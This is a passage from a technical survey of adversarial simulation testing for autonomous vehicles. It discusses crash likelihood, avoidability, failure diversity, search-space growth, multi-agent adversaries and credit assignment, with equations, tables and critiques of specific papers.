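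They compared two ways of searching. *Monte Carlo tree search* builds a tree of possible futures and runs more simulations down the branches that have scored well. The alternative was deep reinforcement learning with trust region policy optimisation, a close relative of proximal policy optimisation. In the table, a score closer to zero means a more likely collision:

| Pedestrians at the start | Simulator steps, tree search | Simulator steps, deep RL | Score, tree search | Score, tree search with sensor errors set to zero | Score, deep RL |
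|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, 2 m from the centre of the lane | 491 million | 0.8 million | −131 | −71 | −62 |
| One, 4 m from the centre of the lane | 1.85 million | 0.8 million | −38 | −15 | −1.7 |
| Two, on opposite sides | 1,610 million | 1 million | −161 | −104 | −52 |

Deep reinforcement learning found a more likely collision than tree search in all three cases. Koren and colleagues' claim that it needed less than 1% as many simulator steps is weaker, because in the second case it needed 43%. The tree search figures are also the average for one run multiplied by 100, to allow for its randomness. A single tree search run needed about 18,500 steps on average in the second case, while deep reinforcement learning needed 800,000. In the other two cases, it needed 16% and 6% as many steps as a single tree search run.

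The scores also differ from true log-probabilities. The model describes a pedestrian who on average holds course, with normally distributed deviations. The log-probability of a disturbance M standard deviations from the average falls with M²/2, but Koren and colleagues subtract log(1 + M) from the learner's reward. Under the normal distribution, a single jolt of M = 4 lowers the log-probability by 8, while four small ones of M = 1 lower it by 2 in total, so the small ones are much more probable. The corresponding reward penalties are 1.6 and 2.8, so training favors the jolt. The path the learner settles on may therefore not be the most probable one even under this model, which Koren and colleagues set by hand.

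They blame the pedestrian for the collisions in the first and third cases, where the pedestrian turns towards the car. Only the second exposed a flaw in the car. The pedestrian walked on at an ordinary pace, and the car reacted too late because it ignored people on the pavement. The fix is to make it take account of them. The second collision was also by far the most likely of the three, but the reward does not steer the search towards the car's mistakes.

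### Avoidable: crashes that a driver could have prevented

Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, ran standard adaptive stress testing with two cars and two pedestrians. They counted any approach within half a metre as a failure and asked for up to 25 failures. All 25 were of the same unhelpful kind: the leading car stopped well short of the crossing, and a pedestrian then walked up to it.

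Their remedy for unavoidable failures uses *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, a set of driving rules that assigns blame for a collision. The rules define a safe distance along the road and another across it. When a car is too close in both directions, it must respond properly, for example by braking at a minimum rate. For a car moving at speed v towards someone who isn't moving along the road, the safe distance along the road is

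$$d = v\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v + a\rho)^2}{2b}$$

where ρ is the response time, a is the most the car may accelerate during that time, and b is the braking it must then apply. With the values that Corso and colleagues use (ρ = 0, b = 6.9 m/s²), a car travelling at 11.1 m/s has a safe distance of 9 m.

The new reward counts a collision as a failure only if the car responded improperly in more than a set fraction of the time steps. In a run without such a collision, that fraction also replaces the miss distance. (The printed formula takes more points away the worse the car behaved, the reverse of what the text describes, so it presumably contains a sign error.)

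Corso and colleagues trained one policy with each reward in a scenario with a single pedestrian and sampled 1,000 runs from each policy. With the standard reward, the car was blameless in most collisions. Typically, the pedestrian walked into the side of the passing car. With the new reward, the car behaved improperly at some point in every collision, and in most of them for more than a quarter of the run. The new reward largely encourages this outcome, so the more useful result is that the car could fail in this way. In one collision, sensor errors led the car to drive straight at a pedestrian who had walked out in front of it.

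Another way to judge whether a failure was avoidable is to see whether a different system avoids it. Lee and colleagues do this with *differential* stress testing. They run two simulators side by side, one with the new system and one with an older one, and reward the learner when only the new system fails. They used it to look for encounters that ACAS X handled worse than its predecessor, TCAS. The simulators share random seeds, so the disturbances match until the systems start to behave differently. The method needs no rules about blame, but it can't find a flaw that both systems share.

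*FREA*, by Chen, Lei and colleagues (2024), uses a learned estimate of what the test vehicle could still do. The method's *largest feasible region* is the set of states from which at least one way of driving keeps the test vehicle out of danger. Chen and colleagues give each state a score h, which is −1 if every background vehicle is farther away than a set distance, and a positive number if any is closer. Then

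$$V(s) = \min_{\pi} \max_{t} h(s_t)$$

The formula finds the worst moment for each way of driving π, then selects the π whose worst moment is least bad. If a car cuts in 12 m ahead and braking is enough to stay clear of it, V is −1. If it cuts in so close that no response keeps the cars far enough apart, V is positive and the state lies outside the region.

The test vehicle's own driving shows only one response in each state, so it isn't enough to identify the whole region. Chen and colleagues therefore collected drives by several driving systems and trained a network on them to estimate V. They then trained the adversarial policy to interfere as much as it can while the test vehicle's present and next states are both inside the region, and otherwise to bring the test vehicle back towards safety.

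They tested the method at junctions in two simulated towns in CARLA:

| Adversary | Collision rate, Town05 | Collision rate, Town02 |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 37.5% | 30.0% |
| Fixed penalty for leaving the region | 11.25% | 24.29% |
| FREA | 5.0% | 5.71% |

A fall in collisions is an odd measure of success for a method meant to find failures. Some of the collisions that no longer occurred were surely unavoidable, but others may have been real failures, and the collision rates don't distinguish between them. The method's infeasible ratio, which is based on the estimated region, fell from 51% to 27% in Town02 but only from 36% to 31% in Town05. This suggests the adversary still often forces the test vehicle into situations where it can't avoid a collision.

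There is better evidence that FREA's results depend less on which driving system the adversary trained against. In Town05, an unguided adversary caused collisions in 36% of runs against a system called Expert when it had trained against Expert, and in 26% when it had trained against another system, PlanT. With FREA, the figures were 4% and 5%. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the estimated region changes with the training settings, because they had little data, and that the adversaries tend to break traffic rules.

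Avoidable crashes matter for training a driving system as well as for testing one. If every response ends in a crash, the system gets the same penalty each time and can't learn which response was better. Mei, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *From Attacks to Curricula*, therefore train on *solvable* scenarios, which some driver could get through safely.

Mei and colleagues start from 480 recorded traffic scenes. For each scene, a network that predicts vehicle movements proposes 32 paths for one background vehicle. A rule-based expert then replaces the test vehicle in the simulator, and a path counts as solvable if the expert completes at least 85% of its route without a collision. The researchers train the network on pairs of paths, one solvable and one not, to make the solvable one more probable. Among about 15,000 proposed paths, the number of unsolvable ones fell from 606 to 20. The paths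 stayed dangerous, with an average minimum time-to-collision of about 0.58 seconds before and after training.

They then trained a driving system on different sets of scenarios and measured how often it crashed on 98 scenes that it had not trained on:

| Training scenarios | Crash rate, normal traffic | Crash rate, adversarial traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of recorded traffic | 18.65% | 40.31% |
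| Ordinary adversarial | 15.95% | 35.77% |
| Solvable adversarial, chosen at random | 14.79% | 33.27% |
| Solvable adversarial, chosen by predicted difficulty | 11.80% | 31.37% |

Compared with replay, the full method cut the crash rate by 6.9 percentage points in normal traffic and 8.9 in adversarial traffic. Solvability accounts for only 1.2 and 2.5 of those points. In normal traffic that is about one test scene in 98, less than the variation between training runs. The small effect isn't surprising, since 96% of the paths were already solvable, though the share was probably lower among the paths used in training because the program picks those most likely to cause a crash.

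In normal traffic, choosing by difficulty helped more, by 3.0 points. A second network predicts the driving system's current chance of getting through each scenario, and the program picks scenarios in proportion to the predicted chance of failure. A scenario with a 20% chance of success comes up eight times as often as one with a 90% chance. This measure of difficulty changes as the driving system improves, while the test for solvability uses the same expert throughout.

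### New: finding more than one kind of crash

A trained policy has a good reason to repeat itself. Suppose that cutting in causes a crash a quarter of the time and that braking in front causes one a fifth of the time. A policy that cuts in with probability p, and otherwise brakes, earns on average

$$J = 0.25\,p + 0.20\,(1 - p)$$

This is highest at p = 1, so the best policy never brakes in front, and the tester never learns about the second flaw. Training can also settle on the worse attack, because the learner uses whichever attack works first more often and gathers less experience of the other. This is probably why each of Kuutti and colleagues' training runs ended with a single way of causing crashes.

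In *Adversarial Evaluation of Autonomous Vehicles in Lane-Change Scenarios* (2020), Chen, Chen and colleagues make use of a learner's tendency to get stuck in mediocre solutions, because each one may reveal a different weakness in the test vehicle. They train 100 adversaries against the same vehicle, each starting from a different random network, and leave out the random exploration that normally helps a learner escape such solutions.

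In their scenario, the test vehicle tries to move into the lane on its left while one learner controls the speeds of three surrounding cars. The usual adversarial reward is *zero-sum*, meaning that the adversary gains exactly what the test vehicle loses. Chen and colleagues add a penalty for breaking traffic rules:

$$r_{adv} = -r_{ego} + \beta\, r_{rule}$$

The test vehicle's reward r_ego is 100 for completing the lane change, −50 for a collision, and otherwise a small amount for speed. The rule term r_rule is −50 when an adversary breaks a rule. An adversary that rams the test vehicle gains 50 for the collision and loses 50β for the violation, a net gain of 0 when β = 1 and 45 when β = 0.1. In the experiments with β = 0.1, the car behind learned to accelerate into the test vehicle.

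With β = 1, Chen and colleagues tested two lane-change systems, both of which completed more than 99% of their lane changes in ordinary simulated traffic. The one trained by reinforcement learning crashed in 90.6% of the adversarial runs. The other, which used hand-written rules about safe gaps, avoided most crashes but completed only 7.1% of its lane changes because the surrounding cars kept blocking it. The reward counts this blocking as a success for the adversary, even though waiting safely while three cars block a lane change is not a driving error.

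Chen and colleagues sort the 100 adversaries by comparing the traffic situations each one produces. Their clustering method starts a new group whenever an adversary is too far from all existing groups, so they don't have to fix the number of groups beforehand. But they set the cut-off distance from a rough guess at that number. They also don't compare 100 short training runs with fewer long ones, so it is unclear how much variety the extra runs added.

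Corso and colleagues put variety into the reward instead. When the search reaches a failure, it earns points for the average distance between the new paths and those of failures it has already found. To compare two paths, they cut each into the same number of segments and average the distances between matching segments. If the paths are 0, 1 and 2 m apart over three segments, the distance is 1 m. In the test with two cars and two pedestrians, the 25 identical failures became three kinds:

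| Kind of failure | Standard reward | Reward for variety |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian walks up to the car | 25 | 15 |
| Car comes too close to a pedestrian | 0 | 4 |
| Second car comes too close to the first | 0 | 6 |

Ten of the 25 failures now pointed to a possible flaw in the driving. The other 15 were still of the old kind. This may be because distance in metres is a crude measure of novelty, since a pedestrian who approaches a stopped car from a new angle also counts as different.

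Javanmardi, Rajesh and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse Safety-Critical Scenario Generation for Automated Vehicles*, define novelty by the geometry of the crash. They use two angles at the moment when the vehicles are closest: the difference between their headings, and the direction from the test vehicle to the other one. Their measure of difference is

$$D = \sqrt{0.5\,\Delta\theta^2 + 0.5\,\Delta\phi^2}$$

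where Δθ and Δφ are the differences between two crashes in these angles, in radians. Crashes less than 0.3 apart count as the same kind. Two side-on crashes whose headings differ by 10 degrees have D = 0.12, so they are the same kind. A crash into the test vehicle's front and one into its back, with both vehicles heading the same way, have D = 2.2.

The search uses a genetic algorithm and no learned driver. The algorithm picks three numbers: the times at which the two vehicles enter the junction and the other vehicle's speed. It scores each run by how close the vehicles came or, if they collided, by how fast they collided. It carries the best candidate of each kind into the next generation, even if other kinds score higher, because an ordinary genetic algorithm tends to fill up with copies of its best candidate.

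Javanmardi and colleagues compared their method with a version that keeps candidates whose three numbers differ. In the intersection run they describe in detail, their method found four kinds of collision, while the other version found six critical scenarios of only two kinds. Their method also had a higher average score over ten runs on a measure of variety, but it was built to increase that measure. The test vehicle moves at a fixed 5 m/s and never reacts, so the experiment maps the ways two vehicles can meet and doesn't test a driving system.

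### Conflicts between the properties, and who sets the rules

Restricting the search to avoidable collisions rules out some paths, so it can lower the probability of the most likely collision but can't raise it. In two of Koren and colleagues' three cases, the search settled on a collision that was the pedestrian's fault. A search restricted to the car's mistakes would have found one that was rarer or, at best, equally likely. Corso and colleagues don't report how much their change lowered this probability.

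Searching for varied failures also leads to less probable ones, since the search must move on from the most probable failure. In Corso and colleagues' method, a single parameter sets how much less probable a failure can be for each metre it differs from the others. Variety can also favour collisions that the tested car can't avoid. A method that searches for every angle of impact will search for rear-end hits too, because they count as a separate kind.

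Mei and colleagues combine two of the properties by choosing, from the solvable paths only, the one with the highest combined probability of occurring and causing a crash. Their adjusted network's paths also stayed nearly as far apart, at 2.71 m on average against 2.77 m. When searching for failures, it makes sense to filter by avoidability first, because an unavoidable collision leaves nothing to fix, and then to use likelihood to decide what to fix first. Crash-rate estimates have to include unavoidable collisions, because people get hurt in those too.

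Whoever runs the test also decides what counts as avoidable. With Corso and colleagues' values, the car's safe distance was 9 m. Allowing a response time of one second instead of zero would have raised it to 22 m and changed the blame for some collisions. They warn that these values affect which failures the search finds. In FREA, what counts as avoidable depends on the distance treated as too close and on the drives used to train the network.

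The expert used to decide which scenarios are solvable can err in both directions. It knows where every other vehicle will be in the next few moments, so it may escape situations that would defeat any driver without that knowledge. But it stays in its lane and responds to danger only by braking or accelerating, so it may fail where a human driver would have swerved.

Whether a crash counts as avoidable also depends on how far back the analysis starts. Half a second before a car hits the test vehicle from behind, the crash may be unavoidable, but ten seconds earlier a driver who checked the mirror might have changed lane. If the analysis covers only the last moments, it will miss planners that repeatedly get into positions where they can't avoid a crash.

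These choices matter most when the developer of the driving system makes them. Under Corso and colleagues' rule, for example, raising the threshold for improper behaviour from zero to a quarter of the time steps would remove every failure in which the car behaved improperly for less time than that. The developer could therefore shorten the list of failures without changing the software, which is a reason to leave the choices to an independent assessor of the kind Liu and colleagues propose.

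## How the search space grows with vehicles and time

A search for collisions has to choose manoeuvres for the background vehicles, and the number of possible choices grows very fast with the number of vehicles and the length of the scenario. The mathematician Richard Bellman coined the term *curse of dimensionality* for this kind of growth while working on dynamic programming, a way of solving a long series of decisions by starting from the last one and working backwards. The *dimension* of a problem is the number of variables needed to describe it. As the dimension rises, the space of possibilities grows so quickly that any practical number of samples leaves nearly all of it unsampled.

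Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, give the standard version of the argument. Suppose a tester wants to know a function of d variables to within an error ε. All the tester knows is that the function is *Lipschitz*, meaning that its value can't change faster than some fixed multiple of the change in its inputs. Laying an even grid over the space then takes on the order of

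$$\left(\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)^{d}$$

evaluations. With ε = 0.1, a cut-in described by three numbers (the gap, the speed difference and the moment of the lane change) takes about 1,000 simulations. The eight numbers that describe Humeniuk and colleagues' two cars would take 100 million. With eight background vehicles there would be 36 numbers, four per car, and the grid would have 10³⁶ points.

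Even this is optimistic for crashes. A run either ends in a crash or doesn't, so the outcome isn't a Lipschitz function of the starting state. If a planner fails only when the gap is between 6.2 and 6.4 m, a grid with a point every metre will miss the flaw. The smallest distance between the vehicles usually changes more smoothly, which is one reason so many searches score runs by how close they came to a crash.

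### Counting the traffic sequences

In the failure search by Feng and colleagues, one network controlled the eight background vehicles closest to the test vehicle on a three-lane highway. Every 0.1 seconds, it gave each of them one of the 33 manoeuvres that Sun and colleagues had used. The number of joint choices at a single step is

$$33^8 \approx 1.4 \times 10^{12}$$

or about 1.4 trillion. Each run covered 400 m. At 30 m/s that takes 13.3 seconds, or 133 steps. With A manoeuvres, V vehicles and T steps, the number of possible sequences is

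$$N = A^{VT} = 33^{8 \times 133} = 33^{1064} \approx 10^{1616}$$

A ninth vehicle would multiply this by 10²⁰², and one more second of driving would multiply it by 10¹²¹.

The figure is an upper bound because a lane change takes one second, and the vehicle can't choose another action until it is over. Accounting for this reduces the count to about 10¹⁵⁸⁷, because nearly all the remaining sequences consist only of speed changes.

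The length of the time step matters far more. *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* (Feng, Yan and colleagues, 2021) used the same 33 manoeuvres but let each vehicle choose once a second. The same eight vehicles over the same 400 m then have 33¹⁰⁴ sequences, or about 10¹⁵⁸, and the exponent is a tenth of what it was. Most of the extra sequences in the finer version differ only by jitter. Braking at 1.2 m/s² instead of 1.0 for a tenth of a second changes a car's speed by 0.02 m/s, and no planner's safety should depend on that. The count therefore depends partly on how the tester describes the traffic.

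### Why a huge space can still be searched

Numbers this large don't necessarily rule out a successful search. Liu and Feng put the board game Go at 10³⁶⁰ states, and a computer program mastered it. That figure is really the number of possible games, with about 250 options at each of about 150 turns, so it is the right one to compare with the traffic count. The traffic problem is smaller than Go with one choice per second and far larger with ten.

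A learner's policy depends only on the current state, so all histories that lead to the same state share one decision, and the learner doesn't have to go through the sequences one by one. Dynamic programming relies on the same fact, so doubling the length of the scenario only doubles the computation, although it squares the number of sequences. Each extra vehicle still adds a lot of computation because it multiplies the number of states.

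A neural network does not list the states. Training adjusts the network's weights, and the number of weights grows slowly as vehicles are added. Feng and colleagues used a network with three layers of 256 units, which has roughly 200,000 weights if it gives each vehicle its own list of 33 probabilities. A ninth vehicle would add fewer than 10,000 weights but multiply the number of sequences by 10²⁰².

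Training follows the policy gradient, which gives a direction for changing all 200,000 weights at once. It doesn't search a grid of weights, which would be even less feasible than a grid over traffic. But the learner may stop at a mediocre solution.

This works only if similar states need similar decisions, so that what the network learns about a 12 m gap also applies at 12.5 m. Giamattei and colleagues' first learner kept a separate entry for every state, so it couldn't generalize in this way, and it did no better than random testing. The grid argument assumes that the tester knows only that the function doesn't change too fast, but testers know much more than that about traffic. Moving the whole scene 50 m down a straight road or swapping two identical cars changes nothing, and a car 100 m behind usually matters very little.

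The best evidence that size alone isn't the obstacle is a comparison in Feng and colleagues' failure search, where they trained the same network to control the same eight vehicles in two ways. Ordinary reinforcement learning got stuck at the start and never raised the test vehicle's crash rate. Dense reinforcement learning, which uses only the states where the choice of manoeuvre matters, succeeded. Both methods had the same space of 10¹⁶¹⁶ sequences, so its size can't explain why one of them failed. Feng and colleagues attribute the failure to the curse of rarity, the difficulty of learning when almost no sample carries information about the event of interest.

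Learning can also be slow in a small search space. In *CRASH*, Kulkarni, Zhang and Behl (2024) trained one adversary against one test vehicle on a two-lane highway, with only eight possible starting positions for the adversary, such as directly ahead or behind and to the left. When the adversary always started behind and to the left, a reward for collisions alone quickly taught it to speed up and hit the test vehicle from behind. When it could start in any of the eight positions, the same reward taught it much more slowly, presumably because accidental collisions are less likely when it starts in front. After Kulkarni and colleagues added a reward based on time-to-collision, the adversary crashed into a test vehicle controlled by a rule-based planner in 97% of episodes and one controlled by a learned planner in 90%.

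### How many choices decide the outcome

The *nominal dimension* of a scenario is the number of variables in its description. For the eight vehicles, that is 1,064 choices of manoeuvre. The *effective dimension* is the number of variables that determine whether the test vehicle crashes. If one car cutting in at the right moment is enough to cause a crash, the effective dimension is close to one, however many other cars are on the road.

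Suppose the tester dictates the manoeuvre at only a few of the 1,064 choices and lets the traffic model make the rest:

| Choices the tester dictates | Number of options |
|---|---|
| 1 | 35,112 |
| 2 | 616 million |
| 3 | 7.2 trillion |
| All 1,064 | 10¹⁶¹⁶ |

Chang and colleagues' cross-entropy search needed 2.2 seconds per simulation. At that speed, one computer could try every option with a single dictated manoeuvre in 21 hours. Every pair would take 43 years, or about a month on 500 machines. Every combination of three would take 500,000 years on one machine, so from there on the search needs guidance. (All this assumes one run per option, though the rest of the traffic varies from run to run.)

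Feng, Yan and colleagues built their method on the idea that the effective dimension of the search space is low. Their program steers at most one background vehicle at a time and leaves the others to drive as recorded humans do. For one of their two test vehicles, it changed an average of 5.4 of the 351 manoeuvres that nearby vehicles made in each mile, or about 1.5%. These changes raised the crash rate from about 1.6 per 10 million runs of 400 m to 4.6 per 100. A few well-chosen manoeuvres can therefore make crashes much more common, but the result doesn't show that they can produce every kind of crash, because the program never steered two vehicles at once.

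Feng, Yan and colleagues support this approach by pointing out that 91.5% of the fatal injuries in American traffic crashes in 2018 happened in crashes involving only one or two vehicles. The statistic is weaker support than it looks, because it counts only the vehicles that crashed and so leaves out a driver who cuts in, forces someone else into a barrier and drives away. It also reflects human driving, whereas an automated vehicle might handle a single bad manoeuvre well and still fail when two happen together. The effective dimension probably also rises as engineers improve the software, because they will tend to fix failures that one car can cause before those that take three.

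Some crashes take three background vehicles. In one that dense reinforcement learning found, a car ahead on the right cut in, a car behind on the left moved right, and a car behind on the right accelerated, which together boxed in the test vehicle. In another crash, a cut-in made the test vehicle brake, and 2.8 seconds later a car behind on the right changed lane and the two collided. The choices made between those two manoeuvres were irrelevant to the crash.

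Driving scenarios are easier to search than Go partly because they have low effective dimension, whereas in Go a stone in one corner can decide a fight in another. The tester also needs to find only some failures, and the test vehicle's software stays fixed and doesn't plan against the adversary, while a Go program has to beat an opponent who answers every move.

In other ways, driving is harder than Go. A Go program that plays against a copy of itself wins about half its games, so it always has successes and failures to learn from. In ordinary traffic, Feng and colleagues' test vehicle crashed only about once in 6 million runs. A Go program also knows the rules exactly and can look ahead, but an adversary can learn how the test vehicle will respond only by running it. Finally, any win in Go counts, while many of the collisions an adversary can cause are useless to an engineer.

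### Several adversaries at once

A single adversary can brake in front of the test vehicle, but a good planner will then move into the next lane. A second adversary can block that lane while the first brakes. If one program controls both, though, it has to choose among joint manoeuvres, whose number grows 33-fold with each added vehicle.

A network can avoid listing every combination of manoeuvres by giving each vehicle its own 33 probabilities, which takes 264 outputs for eight vehicles. It then draws each vehicle's manoeuvre separately, which makes some coordinated behaviour hard to produce. Suppose there is a car ahead in each of the two lanes beside the test vehicle. The test vehicle crashes if exactly one of them cuts in, but if both do, they hit each other. If each car independently cuts in with probability one half, exactly one does so only half the time. The policy can cause the crash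 every time by always choosing the left car, but then the tester never sees the right car cut in.

Forbidding some manoeuvres also shrinks the list of possible actions. *Red-Team Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Braking Scenario* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives each adversary 11 levels of acceleration and 13 steering angles, which would make 143 combinations. It allows steering only when the car is neither accelerating nor braking, which cuts the number to 23. For two adversaries, the joint choices fall from 20,449 to 529.

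*LLM-attacker* and *Challenger*, both from 2025, choose whole paths for the adversaries instead of single manoeuvres. *LLM-attacker* takes candidate paths for each adversary from a traffic forecasting model. It assumes that the vehicles' futures are independent, so it can use each vehicle's own path probabilities without modelling how the vehicles would react to one another. *Challenger* adds adversaries one at a time. It finds a path for the first, treats that path as part of the scene and then looks for a path for the second. If there were 1,000 candidate paths per vehicle, three adversaries would take 3,000 evaluations instead of the billion needed to test every combination. But the first adversary can't set up a crash that only works with the second's help, because *Challenger* picks the first path before adding the second adversary.

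### Splitting the scene into pairs

With four vehicles to steer, the number of states becomes a problem as well as the number of manoeuvres. Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition*, dealt with both in a test at a T-junction, where the test vehicle turns left onto a two-lane road with four other cars on it. They describe each car by its position (15 options), its speed (15 options), its lane and whether its turn signal is on, which makes 900 states. Two cars have 900² = 810,000 joint states, which a computer can list in full, but all five cars have about 590 trillion.

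They therefore split the scene into four pairs, each made up of the test vehicle and one other car. For each pair, dynamic programming works out the probability v(s) that state s will end in a collision:

$$v(s) = \sum_x p(x \mid s)\, v(s')$$

As in adaptive stress testing, x is a disturbance, such as the other car suddenly braking, p(x|s) is its probability in state s, and s′ is the state it leads to. The value is 1 in a collision and 0 when the run ends safely. The computation works backwards from the collisions, so it doesn't depend on finding one by chance.

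When the program then runs the scenario, it picks each disturbance with probability

$$\pi(x \mid s) = \frac{p(x \mid s)\, v(s')}{v(s)}$$

Suppose the other car brakes with probability 0.01. The probability of a collision is 0.5 if it brakes and 0.001 if it carries on. The overall probability of a collision, v(s), is then 0.00599, and the program makes the car brake 83% of the time. Corso and colleagues proved that with exact values of v, every run ends in a collision if one is possible, and each collision comes up in proportion to how likely it is.

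A network estimates the value of the full scene as a weighted average of the four pairwise values and a fifth value, which a small second network learns from runs of the full scene. The weights depend on the state. This works well when the danger comes from one car, since the network can give that car most of the weight. It works poorly when the danger comes from cars acting together. If one car brakes ahead and another blocks the escape lane, each may be harmless alone, so both pairwise values are close to zero, and so is any average of them. Only the fifth value can then reflect the danger.

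Each car has seven possible disturbances, including none, so the four cars have 7⁴ = 2,401 combinations per step. Corso and colleagues let only one car act at each step, which leaves 28 options. The cars can take turns every 0.18-second step, but two can't both brake hard throughout the same second. Corso and colleagues acknowledge that this restriction rules out some of the more complex failures.

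They compared their method with three others. One sampled disturbances at their ordinary frequency, one sampled all disturbances equally often, and one was a cross-entropy search. The table gives the share of runs that ended in a collision:

| Method | One other car | Four other cars |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary frequency | 0.8% | 0.11% |
| All disturbances equally often | 5.0% | 3.3% |
| Cross-entropy search | 0.9% | 0.27% |
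| Dynamic programming (with pairs combined for four cars) | 16.7% | 22.2% |

Dynamic programming found more collisions with four cars than with one, while the other three methods found fewer. Corso and colleagues describe its gain as one to two orders of magnitude. That is true relative to cross-entropy search, but sampling all disturbances equally often did much better than cross-entropy search, and dynamic programming's gain over equal sampling was only about threefold with one car and sevenfold with four. However, the collisions that equal sampling found were far less likely, because it kept combining rare disturbances. The comparison also leaves out the computing needed to solve the pairs and train the combining network.

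In the failure they illustrate from the busier scene, the last car on the left signals a turn but drives straight on, and the test vehicle pulls out in front of it. The mistake involves only two of the scene's five vehicles, which is the situation that splitting into pairs handles best.

### Partners that keep changing

Doreste and colleagues argue that each vehicle should have its own learner, because real drivers decide for themselves and a single program controlling several vehicles may produce unrealistic or even impossible behaviour. They did not test this claim, since they controlled only one vehicle and compared it only with ordinary and random driving.

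The objection matters most when the tester wants likely collisions, because human drivers rarely work together to cause a crash. It matters less when the tester is searching for failures, since three inattentive drivers can box in a car by accident. How the vehicles drive after training is also separate from how they learn.

Separate learners are also difficult to train because each one's partners keep changing. Suppose that when car A cuts in, a crash follows one time in four if car B is blocking the next lane, and one time in twenty if it isn't. Early in training, B rarely blocks, so A learns that cutting in has a value of about 0.05. Later B learns to block and the true value rises to 0.25, but A's memory is full of attempts from when cutting in rarely worked, and A may already have stopped trying it. The value changes even though the simulator and the test vehicle stay the same.

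The usual way to keep those rules fixed is to fix the other vehicles' policies. *Adversarial Deep Reinforcement Learning for Improving the Robustness of Multi-agent Autonomous Driving* (Sharif and Marijan, 2021) puts one adversary among two test vehicles with fixed policies, which turns a three-player game into an ordinary problem with one learner. This doesn't help when several adversaries have to learn to work together. In that case, researchers often use a *centralised critic*, a value network that receives the observations and actions of all the vehicles during training. In the example, it could learn separate values for A's cut-in with and without B blocking, so a change in B's behaviour would no longer make the estimates wrong. After training, the critic isn't needed, and each vehicle drives using only its own observations.

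Kulkarni and colleagues trained an adversary and a test vehicle in turn for five cycles, each against the latest version of the other. The final test vehicle crashed in 20% of episodes against the newest adversary but in 58–62% against the four earlier ones, because it had lost the ability to deal with them. When each side instead trained against opponents drawn at random from all the earlier versions, the test vehicle's average crash rate fell from 64% to 38% over the five cycles. The same method might help a team of adversaries, but Kulkarni and colleagues trained only one and left collusion between several to future work.

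### Credit for a crash

When eight background vehicles surround the test vehicle and it crashes, some of them caused the crash and others were just nearby. If they all receive the reward, the ones that were just nearby learn to repeat whatever they happened to be doing. Wachi (2019), in *Failure-Scenario Maker for Rule-Based Agent using Multi-agent Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, proposed telling the two groups apart by re-running the simulation with some adversaries removed.

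First, the program re-runs the scenario with one adversary at a time. Any adversary that makes the test vehicle fail alone is a class 1 contributor. The program then tries the remaining adversaries in pairs to find class 2 contributors, and so on up to a limit that the tester sets. With eight adversaries, this takes at most 8 runs for singles, 28 for pairs and 56 for triples, while trying every group would take 255. Wachi defends a low limit because few cars interact in most accidents, so the method also relies on a low effective dimension.

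Next, the program divides the reward over time. The main contributor receives one point in total, and its share at each step is proportional to

$$g = e^{-\beta d}$$

where d is its distance from the test vehicle and β sets how quickly the share falls off. With β = 2 and distances of 1, 0.5 and 0 over three steps, the shares are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. The other contributors earn points by the same measure of closeness, with a small discount for those that could cause the failure only with help. Each adversary also has a personal reward for driving normally, which it loses by crashing.

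Both parts of the method can give credit to the wrong car. Removing a car changes how the others drive, so the failure in the re-run may differ from the original one. Closeness is also a poor measure of whether a car caused the crash. A car that brakes 40 m ahead and sets off a chain of reactions gets less credit than one that happens to be alongside at the end.

Wachi tested the method in AirSim, a driving simulator from Microsoft, on a two-lane, one-way road. The test vehicle followed fixed rules, and it failed if it had an accident or arrived very late. The table shows how often it failed in 1,000 episodes:

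| How the adversaries learned | One adversary | Two adversaries |
|---|---|---|
| Personal reward only | 3.4% | 5.2% |
| Adversarial reward added, without dividing it | 5.4% | 6.9% |
| Reward divided by closeness | 42.3% | 56.7% |
| Contributor identification added | 65.6% | 69.2% |
| Balanced training data added | 78.1% | 84.5% |

Adversaries trained only to attack did even better, at 98% and 100%, but nearly always crashed themselves. In the table's last row, they crashed in only about 3% of episodes.

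Dividing the reward over time helped a great deal. Adding contributor identification raised the failure rate by 23 points with one adversary and by 12.5 with two, but it should have made no difference with one, because there is no other adversary to share the credit with. The same pattern appears in Wachi's simpler test, where small discs move around a plane and identification added 19 points with one adversary and 9 with three. Some of the gain must therefore come from something else, perhaps variation between training runs.

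Researchers haven't settled the question of credit since then. In 2025, Srinivasan and colleagues named reward allocation as the main problem in training several adversaries and left that case to future work. *Adversarial Generation and Collaborative Evolution of Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) avoids the problem by giving the vehicles fixed roles. A language model invents one main adversary from traffic rules and accident records, and the program then adjusts the paths of selected background vehicles to take away the test vehicle's room and block its view. This produced 32% more severe collisions on average than earlier methods, but that figure is for the whole system and doesn't isolate the effect of the background vehicles.

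Chen, Wang and colleagues trained a team of background vehicles directly. Their test vehicle had learned to avoid a lead car that brakes suddenly, and it crashed in 5% of runs when the lead car only braked. They then trained the lead car and other background vehicles as adversaries that share information, with a filter that removes illegal manoeuvres, and the crash rate rose to 85%. This comparison mixes the effect of learning with the effect of having more attackers. A single trained lead car might have produced most of the increase.

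Wachi's table compares one trained adversary with two in the same simulator. With the full method, adding the second adversary raised the failure rate from 78.1% to 84.5%, a much smaller increase than the first had produced. Because one adversary already caused so many failures, the rate can't show whether the second exposed flaws that the first never could. Finding out would require counting the different kinds of failure.

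## Why rare collisions stall the learning

Wachi's adversaries always had failures to learn from, since even those trained only to drive normally made the test vehicle fail in 3% to 5% of episodes. A better driving system may fail so rarely that an adversary uses up its whole training budget without learning which of its manoeuvres are dangerous.

Liu and Feng coined the term *curse of rarity* for this problem. The rarer the event, the more data the learner needs, so better driving software makes the problem worse. If a new planner crashes a tenth as often as the old one, the adversary gets a tenth as many crashes to learn from in the same amount of driving.

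### A small space with one rare crash, and a huge space full of them

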